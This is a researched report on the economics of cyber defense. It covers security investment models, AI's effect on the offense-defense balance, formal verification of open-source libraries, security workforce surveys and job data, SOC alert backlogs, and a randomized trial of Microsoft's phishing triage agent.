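A firm that leaves some security risk untreated is not always making a mistake. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) shows that a firm minimizing its own total cost should stop spending on security once the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of curves relating spending to breach risk, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. In one of these families, the most vulnerable systems are not worth protecting because spending barely lowers their risk. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other reasonable curves can push the best amount to 50% or more, so the 37% limit does not always hold, although the stopping rule still does.

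Suppose a firm expects to lose $400,000 a year to breaches, and spending z dollars on security divides that loss by 1 + z/100,000. The table shows the firm's best response as attacks become more frequent, and then as defense also becomes more productive.

| Situation | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
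| Attacks quadruple | $1,600,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Attacks quadruple and each security dollar does four times as much | $1,600,000 | $175,000 | $200,000 |

In the last case, AI has helped both sides equally, and the firm spends 75% more to keep its losses the same. A firm on today's curve whose expected loss is under $100,000 should spend nothing. Murphy and Stone describe many trailing-edge firms as being in roughly this position. Spending nothing stops being the right choice once attacks become more common, but the firm has to notice the increase.

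Murphy and Stone raise the same objection to their own case, that a breach may cost less than preventing it, and give three replies. First, firms that wait may all try to hire at once, when security staff are already scarce. Second, modernizing old systems takes years, and the attacks continue in the meantime. Third, a firm's calculation leaves out harm to others, such as customers whose data leaks or the drivers who panic-bought gasoline after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. Only the third reply would justify regulation if firms planned perfectly. The first is the most relevant to defender labor, because firms that wait until after a wave of attacks may be unable to hire analysts even if they have the money.

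### More to defend, with better tools

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that the question has a single answer. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and asked how AI would strengthen or weaken each. Lohn did not judge whether the original arguments are sound, so the paper describes ways the balance could shift but does not estimate by how much.

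The accompanying policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), predicts that AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code, services and systems to protect, and may make them more complex. Lohn also sees ways AI could reduce defenders' work. If employees get most of their information through one AI provider, a SOC has fewer kinds of outside connection to interpret, though the provider becomes a very attractive target. Equipment with its own built-in AI may not need an internet connection at all.

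Defenders also control the systems under attack. They can slow suspicious connections and require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts critical files, which delays honest users by a few seconds but takes away much of an automated attacker's speed. They can also run powerful AI on their own servers, while an intruder may have to use small models or tiny data transfers to avoid raising alerts. However, defenders need reliability more than attackers do, because a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect.

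In the May brief, Lohn called layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, after Anthropic reported an attack that used its AI, Lohn was warning that such hacking threatens the strategy of defense in depth, according to CSET's summary of the op-ed *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*. Layered defenses are more likely to fail when attackers can make more attempts. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, one in 1,000 gets through. An attacker who has the labor for only ten tries has about a 1% chance of success, while one who has the labor for 1,000 has a 63% chance. Similarly, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, says AI has helped defenders so far but warns that newer models may help attackers more.

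### The case for proving software safe

Lohn's brief concludes that AI that excels at finding new flaws would shift the balance furthest toward attackers, and recommends provable security as protection. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, that a program cannot do certain things whatever its input. In the 100-flaw example, a proof raises the defender's share to 100% for one kind of flaw in one piece of software, so the attacker has no flaws of that kind to exploit there, however much cheap labor it has.

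When Lohn wrote in May 2025, only a few small pieces of software had such proofs, because each took experts years. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). People don't need to read them, which no team could do, because a small program checks them.

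This is the best evidence yet that cheap labor can favor defenders. It is also a rare kind of security work in which checking takes almost no human time, which is the bottleneck in the models of Lijo and of Catalini and colleagues. People are still needed, however. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model of the system and its own definition of "safe", so the scarce skill becomes writing those correctly. Their point is sound, even though their employer, Runtime Verification, sells that skill.

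The October proofs show that programs started from 239 test entry points will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 MB (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They apply only to a model of Linux running on RISC-V chips, while most corporate servers and PCs use x86 chips, which are harder to model. That gap may close. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes what the two security firms believe is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program of a common type.

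For now, people who run current versions of the libraries gain most, because any bug that Claude's work leads a maintainer to fix disappears for them on every kind of chip. Companies with strong engineering teams gain further, because they can ask for proofs about their own code and redo them when agents change it. Trailing-edge firms gain when their suppliers update, which can take a long time. The fix for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed in 2014, was simple, but Murphy and Stone describe customers of industrial control systems and firewall managers waiting weeks for their vendors to ship it, and never receiving it if the vendor had gone out of business.

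A proof of this kind would not have prevented the Equifax breach either. The Struts flaw let attackers pass commands to a program that was running normally, without any memory error, and a fix already existed. Such a proof also doesn't help against an intruder who logs in with a stolen account, the most common way in at NCSA.

### Predictions that data could test

The theories disagree less about mechanisms than about how firms are placed and what they will do, and that is something data can settle.

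| Claim | What the data should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders are past the halfway point in finding flaws | Better models find fewer new flaws each time they scan the same code | Each new model finds as many serious flaws as the last in unchanged code |
| Labor has been the limit on attacks | Attacks rise fastest at small and poorly defended firms, and attackers accept smaller payoffs | Attacks rise equally at firms of every size, or barely rise although capable tools are cheap |
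| Firms underinvest because they calculate, not because they are slow to act | Firms raise spending when similar firms suffer attacks | Firms raise spending only after their own breach |
| A wave of attacks would exhaust the supply of defenders | Security salaries jump while headcount hardly moves | Firms fill new posts quickly, or AI defenders take over the work |
| Proofs shift the balance where they apply | Memory errors vanish from the proved code, and attackers turn to stolen accounts and logic flaws | Attackers keep finding memory errors that the proofs should have excluded |

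Raw counts of attacks are a poor test of the claim about labor, because small firms report few incidents and better detection raises the counts even if attacks don't increase. A better test would compare firms of similar size and industry that patch at different speeds. If Murphy and Stone are right, the slow patchers' breach rate should rise relative to the fast patchers' as attack tools get cheaper, and incident data on the speed of attack and patching should show that defenders have less time to patch.

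## Surveys and job data on security staff and alert backlogs

Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on how many people organizations can hire and how much current work goes undone. Most of the evidence on both comes from surveys. ISC2, ISACA and SANS each survey security staff every year, and all three sell training or certifications, so they benefit when employers worry about skills. The figures on alert backlogs come from companies that sell AI to clear them. Job postings offer a partial check because employers write them to hire people, but the firms that count postings disagree.

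### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million missing workers

The best-known number in security hiring is a worldwide shortage of 4.8 million workers. It comes from ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), for which the membership body surveyed 15,852 people in April and May 2024. ISC2 estimated the existing workforce at 5,468,173, up 0.1% in a year, and the gap at 4,763,963, up 19.1%. The formula is

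gap = (workers employers want over the next 12 months − current workers) − (workers entering the field − workers leaving it)

ISC2 first estimates the US figure. It combines respondents' reports about their own teams with official counts of US businesses by size, adjusts outside estimates such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of security analysts, and projects its own earlier figures forward. It then uses the US result as the baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable outside estimate to check against.

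The workers employers "want" in this formula are those they think they need, whether or not they have the money to pay them. ISC2 states that the gap is not a count of job openings and that hiring freezes do not reduce it. Layoffs increase it. Suppose as many people enter the field as leave it, and a company with 10 security staff believes it needs 14, so its gap is four. If the company lays off two people and still believes it needs 14, the gap grows to six. In 2024, 25% of ISC2's respondents reported security layoffs and 37% reported budget cuts, so employers' cutbacks may explain as much of the 19% rise in the gap as any growth in the work.

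ISC2's estimates of the security workforce and the staffing gap cannot be added together, because ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce for lack of reliable data. Adding them would give the invalid result that nearly half of the world's security jobs are empty.

The survey also describes security staff in general more than SOC analysts. About 14% of respondents worked mainly in secure operations, network monitoring or incident response, and about half were managers or executives. Only 3% held entry-level jobs.

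ISC2 dropped the gap estimate a year later. In its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (December 2025), respondents now rank missing skills above missing people. ISC2 does not seem to have released a 2026 edition yet, so its latest estimate is still the 4.8 million figure, which is more than two years old.

### Staff cuts and missing skills

The 2025 study had 16,029 respondents, a record for ISC2. In the past year, 36% had seen cuts to their security budget, 39% a hiring freeze and 24% layoffs. All three figures were within a point of the 2024 results, though the share reporting budget cuts had been only 30% in 2023. The cuts were more common at large organizations. At those with at least 10,000 staff, 32% of respondents reported layoffs on their security teams, compared with 17% at those with fewer than 100.

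These percentages count people who saw a cut and don't show how deep it was. A respondent whose team lost one person out of 50 counts the same as one whose team lost half its staff. Several respondents may also work for the same large employer.

Respondents reported slightly better staffing in 2025, when 34% said they had the right number of people, up from 30%, and 4% said they had too many, up from 2%. But 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44%. AI was the skill they most often lacked, at 41%, so part of the increase may come from a new requirement that few people have had time to learn.

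SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) summarizes a survey of 947 people by SANS and its certification arm, GIAC. Asked to choose between "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff," 60% chose the first and 40% the second. A year earlier, the two answers were only four points apart. Most respondents (72%) were security leaders, and another 16% worked in human resources or recruitment. The percentages leave out anyone who answered "unknown" or "unsure," according to SANS's full report, *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026).

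A forced choice shows which problem respondents consider bigger, but both could be severe. ISACA (2025), an association for IT audit and security professionals, found that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled positions. The understaffed share was down from 61% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* (2025). This decline fits the slight improvement ISC2 reported.

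Understaffing can also cause skills shortages. In the SANS survey, 60% named lack of time due to workload as their biggest obstacle to training, and 61% reported more stress on their teams over the past two years. ISC2 found that 28% of respondents lacked the time to stay current on security issues and that 47% often felt overwhelmed by their workload. A SOC analyst who spends every shift clearing alerts has little time to learn how to investigate an attack on a company's AI agents, even if the employer pays for the course. Training vendors have an interest in treating skills and headcount as separate problems, but their own data suggest that the two are linked.

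The evidence linking skills gaps to breaches is weaker. SANS reports that 27% of organizations suffered a breach because of gaps in their teams' capabilities. ISC2 found in 2024 that organizations with critical or significant skills gaps were almost twice as likely to report a material breach as those with none. Both results are self-reported, and a team that has just suffered a breach has good reason to conclude that it lacked skills. Only about half of ISC2's respondents were willing to answer the question about breaches.

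Managers and analysts also see staffing differently. In Crowley's 2026 SOC survey, 59% of security executives said management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Only 69 executives answered, so the 27-point difference could easily be 15 or 39, but it is too large to dismiss as chance. Crowley describes the two groups as seeing the same organizations differently, but the survey did not match executives with their own staff, so some of the difference may exist because more executives from better-run organizations responded. Who answered also matters when comparing surveys. SANS's workforce survey mostly reached leaders, who may underestimate shortages that analysts notice.

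Lack of skilled staff was the most common operational challenge in Crowley's survey, but only 14% of respondents named it, so its top ranking deserves limited weight. The rest named problems such as poor visibility across the organization or tools that do not work together.

### What job postings show

CyberSN, a US firm that recruits security staff, counts job postings and sorts them by the work they describe instead of by job title. Its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) found 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of 2026, the fewest for those months in the four years the report covers.

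| January to September | US security postings | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | |
| 2024 | 244,911 | −10% |
| 2025 | 320,210 | +31% |
| 2026 | 235,786 | −26% |

Most of the decline reverses an unusually strong 2025. The 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024, according to *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on the CyberSN data.

The mix of jobs changed more steadily. CyberSN's "defense" category, which includes the analysts and engineers who run and monitor security tools, shrank from 47.1% of postings in 2023 to 41.5% in 2026. Those shares imply about 24% fewer defense postings, while postings overall fell 14%. Over the same period, postings in governance, risk and compliance rose by roughly a third. According to Zorz, much of that growth was in jobs for privacy and cybersecurity lawyers. Similarly, 95% of organizations in the SANS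 survey said regulation affected their hiring, up from 40% a year earlier. A jump that large probably reflects some change in the question or the sample, but both sources suggest that employers are adding compliance staff faster than staff who monitor for attacks.

Other data suggest the opposite. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) uses Indeed's job postings to compare security hiring across the G7. The report is by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Google, IBM, Microsoft and Indeed. There were 9.5% more postings between October 2025 and March 2026 than a year before.

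CyberSN's yearly totals allow a comparison for part of that period. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year figures leaves about 93,200 US postings for the last three months of 2024 and 72,100 for the same months of 2025, a fall of 23%. CyberSN also counted fewer postings in each of the next three months than a year earlier. If both sources are right, US postings fell quickly while postings across the G7 as a whole grew. That is possible if hiring boomed in the other six countries, but a difference in how the two sources collect and classify postings seems more likely.

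They also disagree about AI and about junior jobs:

| Measure | CyberSN, US | Cisco, G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Postings compared with a year earlier | −23% (October–December 2025), −26% (January–September 2026) | +9.5% (October 2025–March 2026) |
| Postings that refer to AI | 14.6% mention AI or machine learning (January–September 2026) | 28.5% require AI skills (October 2025–March 2026) |
| Change in that share | Down 0.5 points in a year | Up from 14.2%, so it doubled |
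| Junior jobs | 9.5% are entry level | 0.7% have a junior title |

CyberSN's share is half of Cisco's, although more postings should mention AI than require it. The two probably use different keyword lists and definitions of a security job. CyberSN's monthly figures did reach 20% in September 2026, so US employers may instead have been later to ask for AI skills. The doubling in Cisco's data is good evidence that employers who advertise on Indeed want AI skills more often than they did, but poor evidence of how many security jobs need them.

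US companies posted 9,215 new security jobs in November 2025, down from 12,071 in January, according to data from the trade group CompTIA in The Wall Street Journal's *Cloudy Outlook for Cyber Jobs as AI Fills Security Gaps* (2026). Much of that decline may be seasonal, because November is usually the quietest month in CyberSN's data, about 26% below average. CyberSN's 2025 average, about 32,700 postings a month, is also roughly three times CompTIA's counts. Comparisons over time are reliable only within one source and for the same months of the year.

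In Cisco's data, postings with a senior title grew 65% in a year, while those with a junior title grew 5.9%. But senior titles make up only 6.7% of the postings and junior titles 0.7%, and the other 92.6% have neither. If those shares describe the latest six months, postings with neither label grew by about 7%, only slightly faster than junior ones. The data do not show a collapse in junior titles. Cisco also acknowledges that a job title is partly a marketing choice. An employer can write "senior" to attract better applicants for the same work.

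### Can a shortage and falling postings both be real?

ISC2's workforce gap could grow without a rise in job postings because it counted the people organizations would like to have, while a posting usually means that the employer has approved the money to hire. In 2025, a third of ISC2's respondents said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 29% said they could not afford people with the skills they needed. If a SOC manager needs three more analysts during a hiring freeze, the gap grows by three but the number of postings stays the same.

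In ISC2's surveys, the main reason respondents gave for shortages changed from a lack of qualified candidates in 2023 to budget in 2024. The two reasons were nearly tied in 2025, when 30% of respondents blamed skills needs on difficulty finding people and 29% on a lack of money to hire enough of them.

Job postings can fall even when the need for staff doesn't. A ten-person SOC that loses two people a year has to advertise two jobs to stay the same size, but if analysts become nervous about the job market and only one leaves, it advertises just one. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 75% of respondents expected to stay with their employer for the next year. Management turnover can also reduce postings. CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, told Zorz that security hiring often stalls when a senior executive leaves, because the new one reconsiders budgets before approving anything. Diamond was explaining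 swings in the hiring of security chiefs, but a team without a chief will probably struggle to get analysts approved as well.

Employers may also spend the money on automated tools instead of staff. The Wall Street Journal describes security chiefs with flat budgets shifting money from labor to such tools, partly to fill gaps in their teams. In a survey of 8,000 security leaders by Cisco, which sells these tools, 36% named AI-powered defense as an investment priority for the next two years and 25% named people. Contract work also makes up a growing share of CyberSN's defense job postings, reaching 12.1% in 2026, up 2.2 percentage points in a year.

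The shortage is mainly of experienced staff. In the SANS survey, 27% of organizations said expert roles, which require at least 15 years of experience, were the hardest to fill, while only 4% said so of entry-level roles. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer. So beginners can be looking for work while a SOC fails to find an L3 analyst. Entry-level jobs can also be slow to fill, taking three to six months according to 38% of ISACA's respondents. But slow approvals and interviews can keep a vacancy open for months even when plenty of people apply.

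Pay is the best way to tell a shortage of workers from a shortage of funded jobs. If employers with money were competing for too few people, salaries should rise quickly, as they should in the rush to hire that Murphy and Stone expect after a wave of attacks. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no raise in the past year, 57% had received a raise of between 1% and 9%, and 20% had received more than 10%. The typical raise was ordinary, which suggests that employers compete hard for some specialists but not for security staff in general.

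Employers seem to pay more for AI skills. According to Cisco, US postings that asked for them advertised a median salary 14.9% above the median for all security postings. The comparison does not control for seniority, employer or city. A senior engineer at a software company would earn more than a hospital's L1 analyst whether or not the posting mentioned AI.

The labor costs in Casoria and colleagues' model imply salaries of roughly $86,000 for an L1 analyst, $113,000 for an L2 and $147,000 for an L3, after removing their allowance for taxes and benefits. Staffing one position around the clock with L1 analysts would cost about $360,000 a year in salaries alone. A small company is unlikely to spend that much just because its employees have started using agents.

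Most likely, organizations have more security work than their staff can do, many will not or cannot pay to close the gap, and experienced people are scarce even for those that will. Training more beginners would help with only part of this, because it would not create funded jobs for them and they would need at least six years to become L3 analysts.

### How many alerts nobody investigates

The claim that security operations centers (SOCs) get more alerts than they can handle usually rests on four vendor surveys. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran one for Crogl. Vectra AI ran another, and Prophet Security ran one in 2025 and one in 2026. Crogl, Vectra AI and Prophet Security all sell products that use AI to detect or investigate attacks, so a larger reported backlog strengthens their sales pitch.

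| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Alerts a day | What the percentage counts | Alerts a day that get attention, if the average share applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon, 2026 | Crogl | 649 | 4,330 | 37% investigated | About 1,600 |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% unaddressed | About 1,100 |
| Prophet, 2026 | Prophet Security | 250 | Median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% uninvestigated | About 70 at the median, 720 at the mean |
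| Prophet, 2025 | Prophet Security | 282 | Mean 960 | About 40% uninvestigated | About 580 |

The highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from the difference between a mean and a median. If nine organizations get 100 alerts a day and a tenth gets 9,100, the median is 100 and the mean is 1,000, a volume none of them has. Prophet's 2026 survey seems to have found a similar distribution, with a few organizations' very high volumes pulling up the average.

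At ten minutes an alert, 100 alerts take about 17 hours, or two analysts' shifts. Many SOCs could manage that, although a team of two could not do it every day. Fuchs of the SANS Institute calculated 94 shifts a day by assuming 4,500 alerts. One or two hires or a modest AI tool might solve the staffing problem of an organization in the middle of Prophet's sample, but hiring could not solve the problem of an organization at the top. Surveys that report only a mean don't show this difference.

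The definition of an alert also varies. A SOC can count every warning its tools produce, or only those left after software removes duplicates, groups related warnings and closes obvious false alarms. NCSA's daily count was about three times the highest survey average even after automatic blocking. Of two SOCs identical to the one in Casoria and colleagues' model, one could correctly report 1,000 alerts and the other 208, depending on which definition each used.

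An alert can be addressed without being investigated. Some respondents would not call an alert investigated if software closed it automatically or an analyst recognized and dismissed it in five seconds. Crogl's 37% of alerts investigated and Vectra's 63% unaddressed add up to 100%, but they may measure different things, so the two surveys may not confirm each other.

Many respondents seem to use the word "investigated" loosely. If ten analysts spent a whole eight-hour day on the 1,600 daily alerts implied by Crogl's averages, they would have three minutes for each, which is enough time to glance at an alert and close it but not to find out what happened on a machine. Either the organizations in that survey have far larger teams than the 2 to 10 people typical of a SOC, or software does much of the investigating, or most of these investigations are quick looks.

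Some respondents may not know how many alerts go unopened. SOCs most often report the number of incidents they handled to their managers. In Crowley's survey, 70% of respondents named this measure, and at least a plurality have done so for ten years running. A SOC that counts incidents has no particular reason to count unopened alerts, so whoever fills in the survey has to estimate. Analysts and executives probably estimate differently, as they did about staffing.

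Between Prophet's two surveys, the share of alerts left uninvestigated fell from about 40% to 28% while volume hardly changed, but this may not mean that SOCs improved. Although chance alone probably would not produce a drop that large with at least 250 respondents each time, nothing shows that the same organizations answered both surveys. A sample with more small companies, or a slightly different question, could produce the same drop without any SOC changing what it does. The difference in mean volume, between 960 and 1,000 alerts a day, is even less informative, because with 250 respondents a single organization that receives 50,000 alerts a day raises the mean by about 200.

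Combining surveys from different sponsors is worse. The figures include 4,330, 2,992 and about 1,000, and three of the four come from the same year, so the differences cannot be a trend. Measuring a trend would require several years of logs from the same organizations, with one definition of an alert and a record of who or what closed each one. The surveys support only the claim that many SOCs do not properly review a substantial share of their alerts. They cannot show whether the backlog is growing or whether AI agents have added to it.

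### How security teams use AI

Surveys agree that security teams have adopted AI quickly but differ on how far adoption has gone. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI, 43% outside any defined workflow and 36% as part of one. For their tools, 38% used a vendor's product unchanged, 31% adapted one, and 20% built their own.

ISC2's results show how much the wording of a survey question matters. It reported in 2024 that 45% of security teams had used generative AI in their tools, and in 2025 that 28% had integrated AI tools into their operations, with another 19% testing them and 22% at an early stage of evaluation. Integrating AI into operations is a stricter test than having a tool that includes it, so the lower figure is not evidence that teams gave up on AI. Crowley's 36% and ISC2's 28% are closer to each other than to the 79%, and they are the better guide to how many SOCs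 have changed the way they work.

Informal use of AI complicates any estimate of how much labor it saves. If an analyst pastes an alert into a chatbot and copies the answer into a report, the SOC has no record of how often such answers are wrong. Crowley warns about results that analysts cannot validate, and organizations often don't put into practice the rules that might prevent this. SANS found that 54% of organizations had AI governance policies, while 38% gave staff comprehensive AI security training.

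In ISC2's 2025 survey, 63% of respondents whose teams used AI security tools said the tools had significantly boosted their productivity, and 21% said the tools had made no meaningful difference. SANS found that 49% of organizations had reduced the time spent on manual analysis. These answers describe how fast the work feels. An analyst who trusts a tool too much, as in Lijo's model, would also report working faster, so only experiments that score analysts' answers can measure the real effect.

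So far AI seems to have changed jobs more often than it has removed them. In the SANS survey, 74% of organizations said AI was affecting the size or structure of their security teams, but only 16% reported a reduction in headcount. Among organizations whose roles had changed, 32% had reduced SOC and security analyst roles, the most common kind of reduction. The share of all organizations that cut these roles is smaller, and the figure doesn't measure how many analysts lost their jobs. Some organizations that cut analyst roles added other roles at the same time. Of the organizations that added roles, 34% had hired specialists in AI and machine learning security.

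### Entry-level jobs and the loss of skills

Cisco's report raises the same worry as Catalini and colleagues, that AI takes over L1 triage first and so removes the work that trains senior analysts. Given the usual experience at each level, SOCs that stopped hiring beginners today would run short of L2 analysts in about three years and of L3 analysts a few years later. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 could not yet detect these shortages, even if they were certain to come.

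Surveys and job data can show how many beginners are entering the field, and the shortage of beginners is older than today's AI agents. ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals, cites 2024 data from ISC2 showing that more than 30% of security teams had no entry-level staff, and 15% had nobody with one to three years of experience. Teams had those gaps when AI triage was still uncommon, so AI cannot be the main cause. Tight budgets are a better explanation, because a team that can hire only one person will usually choose somebody who can work alone.

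In CyberSN's data, entry-level jobs make up 7.3% of defense postings and 24.1% of postings in governance, risk and compliance. That works out to about 7,100 entry-level postings in defense and 8,400 in compliance for the first nine months of 2026, although defense has almost three times as many postings in total. A beginner is therefore more likely to find an opening in writing policies or preparing audits than in watching a network. Compliance work is useful, but it does not teach beginners to recognize an intrusion.

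Organizations have also cut back on moving people into security from other departments. ISACA found that 29% of organizations trained staff from outside security for security roles in 2025, down from 41% the year before. Almost half of its respondents said that more than half of their current security staff had come from outside the field. Cutting this training seems shortsighted, because help-desk workers and network administrators already know how the organization's systems normally behave, which people learn slowly in L1 triage.

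It is much less clear whether AI also erodes the skills of working analysts. In a survey of security professionals by ISC2 (2026), 35% said they spent less time on hands-on work because of AI, 32% said they spent more, and 33% saw no change. If AI were steadily taking practice away from analysts, the first group should be clearly larger than the second. But the question covered everyone in security, and an engineer who now builds AI systems may have more hands-on work while an L1 analyst at the same company has less. In the same survey, 62% said AI had not reduced the need for foundational skills, while 26% said it had.

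The strongest counterargument to the fear that analysts will lose skills by relying on AI comes from outside security. Cisco cites a 2025 experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people who practiced writing with AI made less effort but still did better afterwards when writing without it. People can learn from good examples, and an AI defender that explains why alerts are harmless gives an L1 analyst hundreds of examples a week. But unlike a writer, who can see that a paragraph is better, an analyst who reads a convincing explanation of why a real attack is harmless learns the wrong lesson and may not find out for months.

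Cisco's report recommends that junior staff do some basic tasks by hand in dedicated rotations and check the AI's work. It compares this to airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures in simulators at intervals set by regulators. The comparison is apt, but it leaves out the cost. Regulators require airlines to pay for simulator time, but nobody requires a SOC to pay a beginner to spend ten minutes on an alert that software could close for a few cents. If five L1 analysts each spent one day a week on manual triage, it would take a fifth of their hours, more than the 17% that AI saves in Casoria and colleagues' reference case. A SOC that bought AI because it could not hire would have to give up the time it saved to keep training people who can supervise the AI.

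## Controlled experiments with analysts and AI defenders

A randomized trial can show whether AI makes analysts faster, because researchers assign the tool at random and know the right answer to every case. Security has few such trials, and the companies that sell the tools ran or supported almost all of them. More researchers have tested AI defenders working alone, on recorded attacks or competition puzzles. These tests are easier to repeat, but their results depend heavily on which alerts the researchers chose.

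### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails. The SOC then has to pick out the real phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. Large enterprises can get hundreds or thousands of reports a week, and most are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI defender, the Phishing Triage Agent, that triages these reports. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested it with 167 professional analysts from outside the company.

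Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text of each email and records of where its links led. The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What the analysts knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing about AI |
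| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | Nothing about AI |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | The agent's verdict, its reasons and its usual accuracy |

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would handle them. Each set of 25 had correct verdicts on four malicious and 19 harmless emails, a false "malicious" verdict on one harmless email, and a false "harmless" verdict on one malicious email. For the false "harmless" verdict, Bono also replaced the agent's explanation with a generic one for harmless emails that fit the malicious email's content. The agent therefore appeared to catch four of five malicious emails, close to the rate Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct,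 which was true of the emails they saw. Faster and more accurate analysts earned more, up to $85.

In normal use, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. In the trial, however, the Aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what the result would have been if they had reviewed only the flagged ones. The main measure was the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identified per minute of work (true positives per analyst minute).

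| Agent's accuracy | Share of emails that are malicious | Gain over the control group | Part of the gain from not reviewing "harmless" emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| Perfect | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The headline gain of 6.5 times is for an agent that never makes mistakes, and the gain of 3.1 times is based on both pessimistic assumptions. The best estimate is probably 5.0 times, because it uses the accuracy Microsoft measured and the share of malicious emails in its random sample of real reports.

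Most of the gain comes from analysts reading fewer emails. If 12 of every 100 reported emails are malicious, analysts without the agent have to read all 100, while analysts with a perfect agent read 12. Bono separated this effect from the value of seeing the verdicts by applying the same closing rule to the Blind group, who never saw them. In the headline case, skipping emails the agent judged harmless accounted for 83% of the gain, and knowing the agent's verdicts and reasons accounted for the other 17%. The gain shrinks as malicious emails become more common, because analysts can skip fewer emails, and is between 2.0 and 2.6 times when 30% are malicious.

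Without automatic closure, the agent saved hardly any time. The Aware group took about 51 minutes over all 25 emails and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be chance. They used their time differently, however. Aware analysts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 for the control group, and somewhat less on harmless ones. (Bono's table gives the times per email in seconds, but only minutes fit the totals.)

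### Who should check the emails an agent clears?

Each analyst saw one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. In the Aware group, 46% missed it (roughly 26 of 56 analysts), compared with 17% of the control group (roughly 9 of 52). People call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. Bono found no clear sign of it on the emails the agent flagged. Aware analysts accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, and controls wrongly judged 48% of the same emails malicious, a difference that could be chance.

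Bono takes the result as support for automatic closure. Analysts mostly agree when the agent judges an email harmless, so having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The opposite reading is that the agent's verdicts weakened a check that had been working. Analysts who knew nothing about the agent caught 83% of its planted misses, and under automatic closure nobody would catch any.

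Bono's figures allow a rough comparison of the options for an agent that is 80% accurate, with 25 emails of which five are malicious:

| Who reviews what | Malicious emails caught | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent review all 25 | 79% | About 57 minutes |
| The agent closes 20, and analysts review the five it flags | 70% | About 15 minutes |
| Analysts who see the verdicts review all 25 | About 81% | About 51 minutes |

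An analyst takes about 36 minutes to read the 20 cleared emails and has a slightly better than even chance of catching the one malicious email among them, so each extra catch takes roughly an hour. With 12% of emails malicious, as in Microsoft's real reports, it takes about two hours, or around $120 at the L1 rate in the cost model by Casoria and colleagues. A stolen password can cost a company far more, but many phishing emails do no damage, and the employee who reported the malicious email was already suspicious.

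Bono reports no statistically significant loss of detection from automatic closure with the 80% agent, but the trial was too small to show that the effect was within three percentage points either way, the margin Bono had suggested as acceptable. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of four points, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about eight.

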